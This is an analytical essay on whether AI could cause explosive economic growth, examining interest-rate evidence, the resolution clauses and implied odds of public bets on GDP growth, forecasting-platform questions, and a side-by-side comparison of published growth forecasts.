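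The distribution of the gains from AI could raise or lower interest rates substantially. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a future in which households that are already wealthy gain control of more AI labour. People compete to save beforehand, and one-year interest rates have to rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. In another model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free rate falls to nearly zero.

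*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It compares US government bond yields before and after 30 releases of major AI models from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

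In the simplest model, the average release lowered the consumption growth investors expected by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. But Andrews and Farboodi note that yields could also fall while investors expected faster growth, if the gains went to wealthy households that save a lot, or if AI improved the government's finances and made its bonds safer. The data can't show which explanation is right.

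This weakens the case for using interest rates as an early warning. A jump in long-term real rates to 10 percent would still be hard to explain unless investors expected something extraordinary. But if good news about AI can push rates down, low rates are not strong evidence that investors expect ordinary growth.

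## How do bets and forecasting questions settle whether growth was explosive?

People who bet on explosive growth have to agree in advance on what would count as evidence. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet that US real GDP per person would rise at least 15 percent above its earlier peak within a single year, by the end of 2033. The economist Ben Moll and Andrew Ho took the other side. The bet's threshold is half the usual one and covers only the US, so MacAskill's side could win even if GWP grew by far less than 30 percent.

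### The clauses of the 2026 bet

The agreed terms, in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), name one official series, the quarterly figures for real GDP per person from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). This prevents arguments about which deflator or measure of output to use. If Y_Q is real GDP per person in quarter Q, MacAskill's side wins when

Y_Q ≥ 1.15 × max(Y_s), taken over all quarters s up to Q−4

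The comparison stops a year before Q because measuring from last quarter's peak could require 15 percent growth in three months. Quarterly data also show mid-year jumps that annual totals would split between two years. If output per person jumps by 15 percent on 1 July and stays at that level, the third quarter qualifies.

If a bet measures growth from the previous peak in output, a recovery to that peak doesn't count as explosive growth. This rule matters more with quarterly data, which can show a deeper slump than annual data. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020 as a whole, but by nearly 10 percent from the last quarter of 2019 to the second quarter of 2020, according to *Global real GDP will reach a new peak in the second quarter* (Johnson, 2021). Returning to the old peak within a year meant growth of about 11 percent. After a slump of slightly more than 13 percent, the same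 recovery would have meant growth of 15 percent.

Another clause limits the population to humans. If official statistics ever counted AI systems as people, output per person could fall during a boom. One AI system for every human would halve it. Moll posted the recession clause on X and MacAskill posted the humans-only clause, so each guarded against losing on a technicality.

The bet ends as soon as a BEA release shows a qualifying quarter. Otherwise MacAskill's side loses when BEA first publishes an estimate for the last quarter of 2033, probably in early 2034. Waiting for that estimate avoids a dispute over whether the quarter counts if its data appear after the deadline.

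BEA normally publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP. If a release shows growth between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the third estimate decides the outcome. That band is wide enough for ordinary revisions. In September 2026 BEA raised its estimate of second-quarter growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). Because these are annual rates, the revision changed the level of output by less than 0.2 percent. Revisions could be much larger in a fast-changing economy, and growth could well fall within the band. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, US GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the year to early 2030, or about 15 percent per person.

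Data revisions can decide the bet before it ends but can't reopen it afterward, and two of its clauses combine oddly. Suppose BEA's third estimate for a quarter in 2030 is 12 percent, and BEA revises its data in 2032. A revised figure of 16 percent would win the bet for MacAskill's side, but 15.2 percent would fall inside the band, so the third estimate of 12 percent would apply instead.

If BEA abandons the series or the result is unclear, a neutral arbiter decides. The bettors haven't chosen one yet, and agreeing on a person may be harder once they know which answer each side needs. A single missing estimate can also cause trouble. After the US government shutdown of late 2025, BEA published only two estimates of third-quarter GDP, so a close result in that quarter would have had no third estimate to settle it.

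No clause of the bet requires AI to have caused the growth, despite the title. US real GDP grew by 17 to 19 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, as the country armed for the Second World War, and by roughly 15 to 18 percent per person. A similar mobilisation could win the bet for MacAskill's side. Leaving out the cause is still sensible, because people could dispute it for years after agreeing on the growth rate.

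The stakes total $60,000 against $240,000, divided among three pairs of bettors so each person knows who owes what. The bettors index the stakes to consumer prices so inflation doesn't erode the payment. Nobody holds the money in escrow, so the bettors don't have to lock up $300,000 for seven years, but payment depends on their reputations.

### Barnett's bets on world output

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made two earlier bets, in 2023, that come closer to the usual definition. *Explosive Growth Bet*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, gives the terms of both. Barnett beats Ted Sanders if, by 1 January 2043, either real GWP or world primary energy consumption in any single year exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak. He beats Caplan only if GWP passes that threshold by then. Erdil and Besiroglu use the GWP condition to define explosive growth.

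Caplan's terms are much shorter than those of the 2026 bet. They specify no data source, and they could lead to a dispute about 2042 because no agency will have published that year's GWP by 1 January 2043. They also cancel the bet if either man dies, so GWP could pass the threshold without anyone winning.

Barnett's question on the play-money market Manifold, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, fills some of these gaps. It covers every year before 2043, uses inflation-adjusted growth, and can be resolved with figures from the World Bank, the IMF, the United Nations or another highly credible institution. Barnett reserves the right to exclude unreliable sources, even though he has a bet with Caplan on the same question.

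A forecasting question that accepts any of several sources is more likely to resolve positively. The World Bank's headline figure uses market exchange rates, which give the United States more weight than the IMF's PPP rates do, so an American boom could push global growth past the threshold in the World Bank's figure but not in the IMF's.

Caplan expects resource, distribution, technological and above all political bottlenecks to prevent the boom. He asks how GWP could "more than double in a year" when building permits can take a decade. But Barnett would win the bet if GWP rose by slightly more than 30 percent, so slow permits would have to keep growth far below the doubling Caplan questions.

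Caplan's later bet with Holden Karnofsky handles measurement differently. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets the condition that real GWP in some year by the end of 2044 is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it, "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Caplan promises to count production that official statistics miss, such as machines that autonomous AIs build in space for their own purposes. Karnofsky would win $5,000 and Caplan $1,000, both indexed to consumer prices.

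The wording protects Karnofsky from narrow official statistics, but it makes Caplan the judge of his own bet. Karnofsky could also win without a single year of explosive growth. GWP would quadruple in 20 years at an average of 7.2 percent a year, and a catastrophe that halved output would also count as a win for him.

### What the odds reveal about belief

At 4:1 odds, someone who stakes $1 to win $4 breaks even by winning one time in five, so the 2026 terms give the implied probability as 20 percent. That calculation assumes a dollar is worth the same to a bettor whichever side wins. But explosive growth would probably make many bettors richer, and an extra dollar matters less to a rich person.

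Let m be the value to a bettor of an extra dollar in the boom, relative to its value without one. The break-even probability p satisfies 4mp = 1−p, so

p = 1 / (1 + 4m)

A simple assumption is that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and a tenth as much to someone ten times as rich.

| Bettor's income in the boom, relative to no boom | Value of an extra dollar, m | Break-even probability |
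|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 20 percent |
| 15 percent higher | 0.87 | 22 percent |
| Twice as high | 0.5 | 33 percent |
| Ten times as high | 0.1 | 71 percent |

A bettor who expected the boom to make them ten times as rich would have to think it more than 71 percent likely before backing it at these odds. Someone with the same expectation could think the boom 60 percent likely and still bet against it, because they would lose the bet only if they became rich enough for the money to matter little. If AI would instead halve someone's income in the boom, an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to them then, and backing the boom would be useful insurance at any probability above 11 percent.

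Early settlement reduces the problem because the 2026 bet can pay out in the first qualifying quarter, when average output may be only a little more than 15 percent above its old peak. But people who think the boom will continue can already expect to become much richer, so 22 percent is probably too low for them.

Indexing to consumer prices keeps the purchasing power of the stakes constant but does not correct for the winner's greater wealth. Barnett's bets go further and set the stakes in shares. Sanders risks the future value of $4,000 in VOO, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, against $1,000 from Barnett. Caplan risks $2,000 in the index against $500. He uses the index because $2,000 in cash will be a "trivial sum" in 2043 if Barnett is right.

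If the boom made Barnett ten times as rich and the shares ten times as valuable as they would otherwise be, with prices unchanged, the break-even probability would return to 20 percent. If Barnett were ten times as rich but the shares were worth only three times as much, m would be 0.3 and the break-even probability 45 percent. The second case is quite possible, because much of the gain could go to AI companies outside the index, or to workers and governments. Caplan also doesn't mention dividends in his terms. Reinvesting dividends of 1.5 percent a year would make both payments about a third larger by 2043, without changing the odds.

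MacAskill avoids part of the problem by playing for charity. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give $40,000 to a group working on subjects such as AI safety. The value of that gift doesn't depend on how rich MacAskill has become, though it could arrive too late to do much good. (The terms say that "he" chooses the charity, without making clear which man that is.)

Even when money keeps its value, the odds people accept show only a limit on the probability each assigns. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which Sanders wrote with Ari Allyn-Feuer, gives a chance below 1 percent that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. If the chance of losing to Barnett were also 1 percent, Sanders would expect to gain about $950 from the bet, before any change in share prices. Moll and Imas call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to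 15 years, so Moll's probability is presumably far below 20 percent too. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the economist Alex Tabarrok sides with Moll but thinks the disagreement is genuine.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms ask many people for probabilities, but small changes in wording or participants can produce very different answers. In July 2025, traders on Barnett's Manifold question gave GWP a 45 percent chance of passing 130 percent of its earlier peak before 2043. The version for 2040 stood at 36 percent, the one for 2035 at 25 percent (in May 2025), and the one for 2027 at 3 percent (in July).

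In November 2025, forecasters gave Caplan an 85 percent chance of winning on almost the same condition in Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024). That leaves at most 15 percent for Barnett, a third of the Manifold figure. Metaculus resolves its questions on Caplan's bets by the outcome of the wager, according to *Will Bryan Caplan win bet that global temperature will not rise*, so the death clause could affect this question too, but it can't plausibly explain a 30-point gap. The two groups of forecasters differ, and Manifold traders have little reason to tie up play money until 2043 to correct a bad price.

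Metaculus forecasts don't agree with one another either. In October 2025, forecasters gave January 2055 as the median date for world real GDP to "first exceed 130% of its highest level from any previous year". They gave a one in four chance of this happening by December 2035, already well above the 15 percent they gave Barnett for 2043. On another question, listed with Barnett's *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* (2020), the median for the highest world growth in any year this century was 11.2 percent. The upper quartile was 30.1 percent, which implies roughly a one in four chance of passing 30 percent by 2100, while the first question's median implies an even chance by 2055. Only 43 to 114 people forecast on each of these three questions, and they may not have been the same people.

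The deadlines of doubling questions can be unclear. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020) has a 2050 deadline, and forecasters gave such a doubling a 43 percent chance in October 2025. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018) asks whether a four-year doubling will come before "the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles", and stood at 57 percent. Both questions are scheduled to resolve in January 2050. If that date were a deadline for the second question, its probability couldn't exceed 43 percent, because a positive answer requires a four-year doubling. Forecasters may be treating it as open-ended. A similar question, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), stood at 61 percent.

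Some questions measure the timing of growth relative to when AI reaches a certain level. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) asks about growth of "at least 30.0% in any of the subsequent 15 years", and forecasters put the probability at 58 percent. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) asks when world real GDP will be 25 percent higher than in any previous year. By October 2025, the median forecast was 3.4 years after artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a one in four chance that the growth would come at least 1.6 years before AGI. Such questions need an agreed test for AGI as well as for growth.

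Several Manifold questions show how easily a definition can miss its target:

- *When AI has achieved AGI, will U.S. nominal GDP at least double* asks about ten years of nominal growth. Inflation of 5 percent and real growth of 2.1 percent would be enough, so its 72 percent probability has little to do with explosive growth.
- *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high* sets the record at 8.7 percent, in 1950. Growth was about twice as high during the Second World War, so the economy could meet the condition without setting a record. An earlier version of the rule used a quarterly rate of 13.4 percent instead.
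- *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?* describes a tenfold rise as growth of 1,000 percent, when it is 900 percent. Traders gave it a 10 percent chance in July 2025. It would take average growth of 26 percent a year.
- *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* requires a population above 2 million, which excludes very small economies but not Ireland. Only the words "due to AI" would exclude another accounting jump like Ireland's in 2015, and someone would have to judge the cause.

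### Testing the contracts on hard cases

The table shows whether the person betting on dramatic change would win each bet. Each row describes everything unusual that happens before the deadline.

| What happens | 2026 bet | Barnett–Sanders | Barnett–Caplan | Caplan–Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World and US output fall by 20 percent, then rise by 30 percent | No | No | No | No |
| US output per person rises by 20 percent in a year, other countries grow by 3 percent | Yes | No | No | No |
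| China's output doubles in a year, other countries grow by 3 percent | No | No | No | No |
| World energy use rises by 35 percent in a year, GWP by 5 percent | No | Yes | No | No |
| GWP and US output grow by 7.5 percent every year | No | No | No | Yes |
| AIs build an economy in space four times the size of today's GWP, outside official statistics | No | No | No | Yes |

The 2026 bet ignores booms outside the United States, while the bets on GWP would miss even a doubling of China's output.

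The energy clause protects Barnett if machines expand physical production faster than GDP records it, but it also needs a rule for counting energy. Statisticians can count solar power as the electricity it produces, or as the fuel that power stations would have burned to produce the same amount. Suppose new solar panels add 100 exajoules of electricity in a year to a world that uses 600 exajoules of primary energy. Consumption rises by 17 percent if statisticians count the electricity. If they count the fuel instead, and power stations turn 40 percent of their fuel into electricity, consumption rises by 42 percent, which is enough for Barnett to win.

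A change in the price index is harder to handle in a contract. The 2026 bet is settled on whatever figures BEA publishes, even if a new deflator for AI sharply raises measured growth. Freezing today's method would avoid the jump, but the bettors would need someone to keep calculating the old series. A better rule would be to compare both periods using a single release, after the agency has applied the new method to earlier years. If the agency changes only the latest figures, the judge should be allowed to remove the resulting break in the series.

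If a data series is abandoned altogether, people have to decide the outcome. The 2026 bettors would need to choose an arbiter, Barnett's question allows another credible institution, and Caplan would judge the outcome himself. Caplan's first backup judge is Tabarrok, who has now taken a public position on the similar bet between Moll and MacAskill. Tabarrok could still be fair, but this is a reason to choose judges whom both sides have approved.

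### The minimum a definition must specify

A resolvable definition must specify the following points before anyone knows the outcome. The example is one possible version of the usual 30 percent definition.

| Point to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity and territory | Total real GDP of the world |
| Source and weights | The IMF's World Economic Outlook, with countries weighted at PPP |
| Growth rule | A calendar-year total more than 30 percent above the highest earlier year |
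| Period covered | Every year from 2027 to 2042 |
| Deciding data | The April 2044 edition, for all years |
| Revisions and close calls | The published figures decide, to one decimal place, and later revisions don't count |
| Changes of method | Compare years on the same method, with a named judge correcting any break |
| Missing data | The World Bank's PPP series, then the named judge |
| Cause | Any cause counts |

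A per-person definition must also specify who belongs to the population. A bet needs further terms for the currency or assets at stake, the payment date, and what happens if a bettor dies.

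## What do current growth forecasts claim on a common scale?

Forecasts of growth with AI range from under 3 to 100 percent a year, but they refer to different economies, periods and conditions. Most of the well-known high forecasts are only a sentence long, and Moll and Imas quote three of these. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year "and beyond" in the following decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

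Elon Musk endorsed Douglas's post and has separately predicted that the economy will grow tenfold in ten years. That is an average of 26 percent a year, so the prediction could come true without growth exceeding 30 percent in any year.

Moll and Imas convert Douglas's remark to growth of 100 percent a year, assuming that output doubles every year. But the remark could also describe an economy that doubles two or three times during the decade, which would mean growth of 15 or 23 percent a year.

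### Cunningham's collection

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham lists 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, published between March 2023 and September 2025. Ten are for 1.5 percentage points or less, and two are for 2.5 and 2.8 points. The other two are for 18 points, from Korinek and Suh, and 30 points, from Epoch AI's GATE model.

Both high figures are total growth rates. Growth in Korinek and Suh's model rises about tenfold to 18 percent, so AI adds roughly 16 points. GATE's 30 percent is growth in gross world product, and AI accounts for about 27 points of it.

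Moll and Imas cite the collection as evidence that AI insiders often predict double-digit growth. The November 2025 version is weak evidence for that, because most of its entries come from economists, banks and international organisations, and one of the two high figures is an economist's. Moll and Imas themselves call annual growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though not a forecast. That would be near the top of the list. If growth without AI is 2 percent, their baseline implies that AI adds 2 to 3 percentage points a year, which makes output after 15 years 34 to 54 percent higher than without AI.

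### How the Anthropic Institute's scenarios work

Korinek and colleagues use one model to produce both low-growth and high-growth scenarios. In the model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of American workers. Each scenario sets three main numbers for 2030: the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much more productive it makes the work.

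In the substantial scenario, AI is involved in 12 percent of all work (40 percent of the 30 percent it can affect). Total factor productivity rises by about 3 percent, calculated with nearly the same formula as Acemoglu's. GDP rises much more, by 8.3 percent, because AI does three quarters of that 12 percent by itself, which shifts the work from labour to capital. This raises the return on capital, and the capital stock becomes 14 percent larger than it would be without AI. The extra capital adds between 5 and 6 percent to GDP, and higher unemployment subtracts about half a percent.

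In the extreme scenario, AI is involved in 30 percent of all work, more than doubles productivity on it, and does nine tenths of that work alone. The capital stock is 56 percent larger by 2030 and contributes more to the rise in GDP than productivity does, so the result depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. The extreme scenario raises GDP by 32 percent in the main version and by 21 to 43 percent under the alternatives that Korinek and colleagues test.

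The growth rates in the paper are changes in logarithms. The extreme scenario's 15.4 percent is 16.6 percent as an ordinary annual rate, or about 16 percent per person. MacAskill's side would win the 2026 bet with that rate, although the logarithmic figure makes it look like a close call. The table uses ordinary rates, and its dollar figures come from the interactive version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

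| United States at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work involving AI | None | 4 percent | 12 percent | 30 percent |
| GDP in 2025 prices | $33.5 trillion | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Average growth per year since 2024 | 2.0 percent | 2.3 percent | 3.4 percent | 6.9 percent |
| Growth over the last year | 2.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 5.5 percent | 16.6 percent |

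The level of GDP in 2030 can give a very different impression from the growth rate by then. In the extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 1.5 times its 2024 level, a gain equal to about 14 years of ordinary growth. If the economy had grown by 16.6 percent in all six years, output would be 2.5 times its 2024 level.

Growth of 16.6 percent would be about eight times the ordinary American rate. In this scenario, labour's share of income also falls from 60 to 45 percent and unemployment reaches 12 percent, so "transformative" is a fair description. But the growth rate is just over half the explosive threshold, and it applies only to the United States. If other countries grew by 3 percent, GWP would grow by about 6.5 percent at market exchange rates.

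Growth is still rising when the scenario ends. If the same curves continued, growth in the model would peak at roughly 20 to 25 percent a year in the early 2030s, then slow as AI ran out of cognitive work to take over. This doesn't rule out growth above 30 percent, because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and most of the feedback between research and automation. According to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed the model thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, while others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

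### What people predict when asked

AI developers and economists disagree about future growth much less in surveys than their best-known representatives do in public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey of academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected US GDP to be growing by 2.5 percent a year by 2030.

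A median doesn't show how many people in each group expect something extreme, and 2030 is earlier than the dates many AI developers have in mind. The survey also came out in March 2026, and by September Moll and Imas were writing that an explosion in AI capabilities was already happening. Still, the result is good evidence that working at an AI company doesn't by itself make people expect double-digit growth within a few years.

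The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario with exceptionally rapid AI progress. If it happened, they expected growth of 3.3 percent in 2030 and 3.5 percent in 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). Even the 2050 rate is below Moll and Imas's baseline, so the effect on growth is small on the scale of this debate, although the Forecasting Research Institute calls it potentially major.

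Growth forecasts may depend as much on how people are asked as on who they are. When the general public was asked about GDP, the median forecast was 2.5 percent. Korinek and colleagues instead asked American adults what AI would do and used their model to convert the answers into growth rates. The median was 5.3 percent, and the middle half of the results ran from 3 to 10 percent. Only 3,259 of the 10,980 respondents answered every question needed for this calculation, and the two surveys used different samples. But the gap suggests either that people don't think through what capable AI would mean for growth, or that the model links AI to growth too strongly.

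### The forecasts side by side

The table combines these forecasts with some from earlier sections. It also includes ARK Invest, an investment manager that considers 7 percent growth plausible, according to Harford (2025), *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* A dash marks anything the quoted forecast does not specify. The last four rows show how likely a given growth rate is, which Davidson's 2021 report describes in words instead of a number.

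| Forecast | Whose output | Total or per person | Single year or average | Horizon | Condition | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median in every surveyed group, 2026 | US | Total | Single year | 2030 | None | 2.5 percent |
| Surveyed economists, 2026 | US | Total | Single year | 2030 | Very rapid AI progress | 3.3 percent |
| Moll and Imas, 2026 | Advanced economies | Total | Average | 10 to 15 years | None | 4 to 5 percent |
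| Korinek and colleagues, substantial, 2026 | US | Total | Single year | Start of 2030 | AI involved in 12 percent of work | 5.5 percent |
| ARK Invest, 2025 | – | Total | – | – | – | 7 percent |
| Amodei, 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | 10 to 15 percent |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme, 2026 | US | Total | Single year | Start of 2030 | AI involved in 30 percent of work | 16.6 percent |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | – | Total | – | 20 years | Full automation | 18 percent |
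| Musk | – | – | Average | 10 years | – | 26 percent |
| GATE, 2025 | World | Total | Single year | 2035 | Enormous early investment | 30 percent |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | – | – | – | The decade ahead | Superintelligence | 30 percent or more |
| Douglas, 2026 | – | – | – | The 2030s | – | 15 to 100 percent, depending on the reading |
| Clancy, 2023 | – | Per person | A decade or more | – | AI does most or all human tasks | 20 percent or more: 10 to 20 percent chance |
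| Besiroglu, 2023 | World | Total | A decade or more | – | AI does most or all human tasks | About 20 percent or more: 65 percent chance |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | World | Total | Single year | This century | None | Over 30 percent: about an even chance |
| Davidson, 2021 | World | Total | – | By 2100 | None | Over 30 percent: plausible |

An expected growth rate should be treated separately because it averages over several possible futures. Wachter and Wachter estimate that AI will add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, and they put expected long-term growth at about 7 percent a year, with substantial risk. The 7 percent figure matches ARK Invest's number but may describe something quite different. Equal chances of 2 percent and 12 percent growth also give an expected value of 7 percent, even though growth would not be 7 percent in either case.

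### Conditions that get lost

Korinek and Suh's forecast of 18 percent growth is the clearest example of a forecast listed without the assumption behind it, which is full automation within 20 years. Cunningham states the assumption in his summary of the paper, but the main table shows only "+18%", next to forecasts that don't assume full automation. If full automation takes five years instead, output doubles every four years, growing 19 percent a year. In their model, faster automation mainly makes the boom start sooner.

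Harford writes that, according to Epoch AI, growth could exceed 20 percent "once certain preconditions are met", but he doesn't name them. In GATE, the condition is that AI has automated about 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Cunningham quotes a GATE result of 12 percent growth with 40 percent of tasks automated, so the growth rate must also depend on other settings.

GATE's figure of 30 percent growth by 2035 depends on about $25 trillion of investment in AI in 2025. The model calculates what an ideal planner would do, and that is how much the planner would have invested. Actual investment was not on that scale. Potlogea and Ho suggest that one reason may be that AI companies can capture only a small part of the benefits they create. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, said at the time that he did not expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years, and that his timelines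 for such growth were longer.

Comparing forecasts without their conditions can produce very large gaps. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percent, and that the gap between them approaches a quadrillion dollars by 2035. That gap must be cumulative, because even if US GDP grew by 32 percent a year from $30 trillion, it would reach only about $480 trillion in the tenth year. The 30 percent also matches GATE's figure, which is for the world and already includes ordinary growth.

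Aschenbrenner's sentence comes from a chapter about the move from human-level AI to superintelligence, context that the quotation omits. Besiroglu's 65 percent is likewise conditional on AI that can do most or all human tasks. Without that condition, his probability falls to the 52 percent calculated earlier. Clancy gave no probability for the condition, but if it were Besiroglu's 80 percent, Clancy's estimate would fall to between 8 and 16 percent.

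### What remains when the definitions match

Differences in definition explain much of the spread among forecasts above about 15 percent, where Douglas, Musk, and Korinek and Suh could all be describing similar economies. These differences explain much less of the gap between forecasts of 3 and 15 percent.

The growth figures from Moll and Imas and from Amodei could in principle describe the same future, but Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely during this period. They would therefore reject the earlier example in which output doubles in 15 years but most of the growth comes in the last five, even though its average rate is within their range. Its final rate, 10.4 percent, is within Amodei's.

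Their reasons are mostly about the economy, since they call themselves "extremely bullish" on AI. They argue that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy
- people keep spending heavily on the things it automates
- there are buyers for the output, and firms invest to produce it
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value
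- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result

This list may be too demanding for a threshold of 10 percent. The extreme scenario passes that threshold without automating any physical work, and very little of its growth comes from faster research. Research could still matter in another way, because Anthropic thinks this scenario would probably require AI that improves itself.

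Clancy put the probability of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent and Besiroglu put it at 65 percent, even though they agreed on a definition and a condition. Trammell's estimate, roughly even odds of a tenfold rise in growth in a fully automated economy, falls between theirs. Besiroglu thinks explosive growth would be likely unless AI proved unable to do about a quarter of all tasks, or automation took something like a century. Clancy replies that people have been automating work for more than a century while US growth has stayed near 2 percent. He expects the remaining human tasks to keep holding growth back unless automation becomes much faster or complete. I think Clancy is right that past automation is a reason not to assume growth will accelerate, but it is weaker evidence about AI that could take over many kinds of work at once.

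Forecasters also disagree about how much work AI will do. Acemoglu's estimate covers 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, while GATE projects that AI could automate most tasks within two decades. Those assumptions would lead to very different growth rates even in the same economic model.

The surveyed economists' 3.3 percent is harder to explain this way, because their forecast is already conditional on very rapid AI progress. Slow adoption could account for some of the difference from the extreme scenario. If AI had that scenario's capabilities but people adopted it only as fast as in the modest scenario, it would be involved in 10 percent of work in 2030 instead of 30 percent.

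Data on AI use could start to show which scenario is most accurate before GDP data does. The curves in Korinek and colleagues' model imply that the share of work involving AI would rise from about 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to about 2 percent by the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one.
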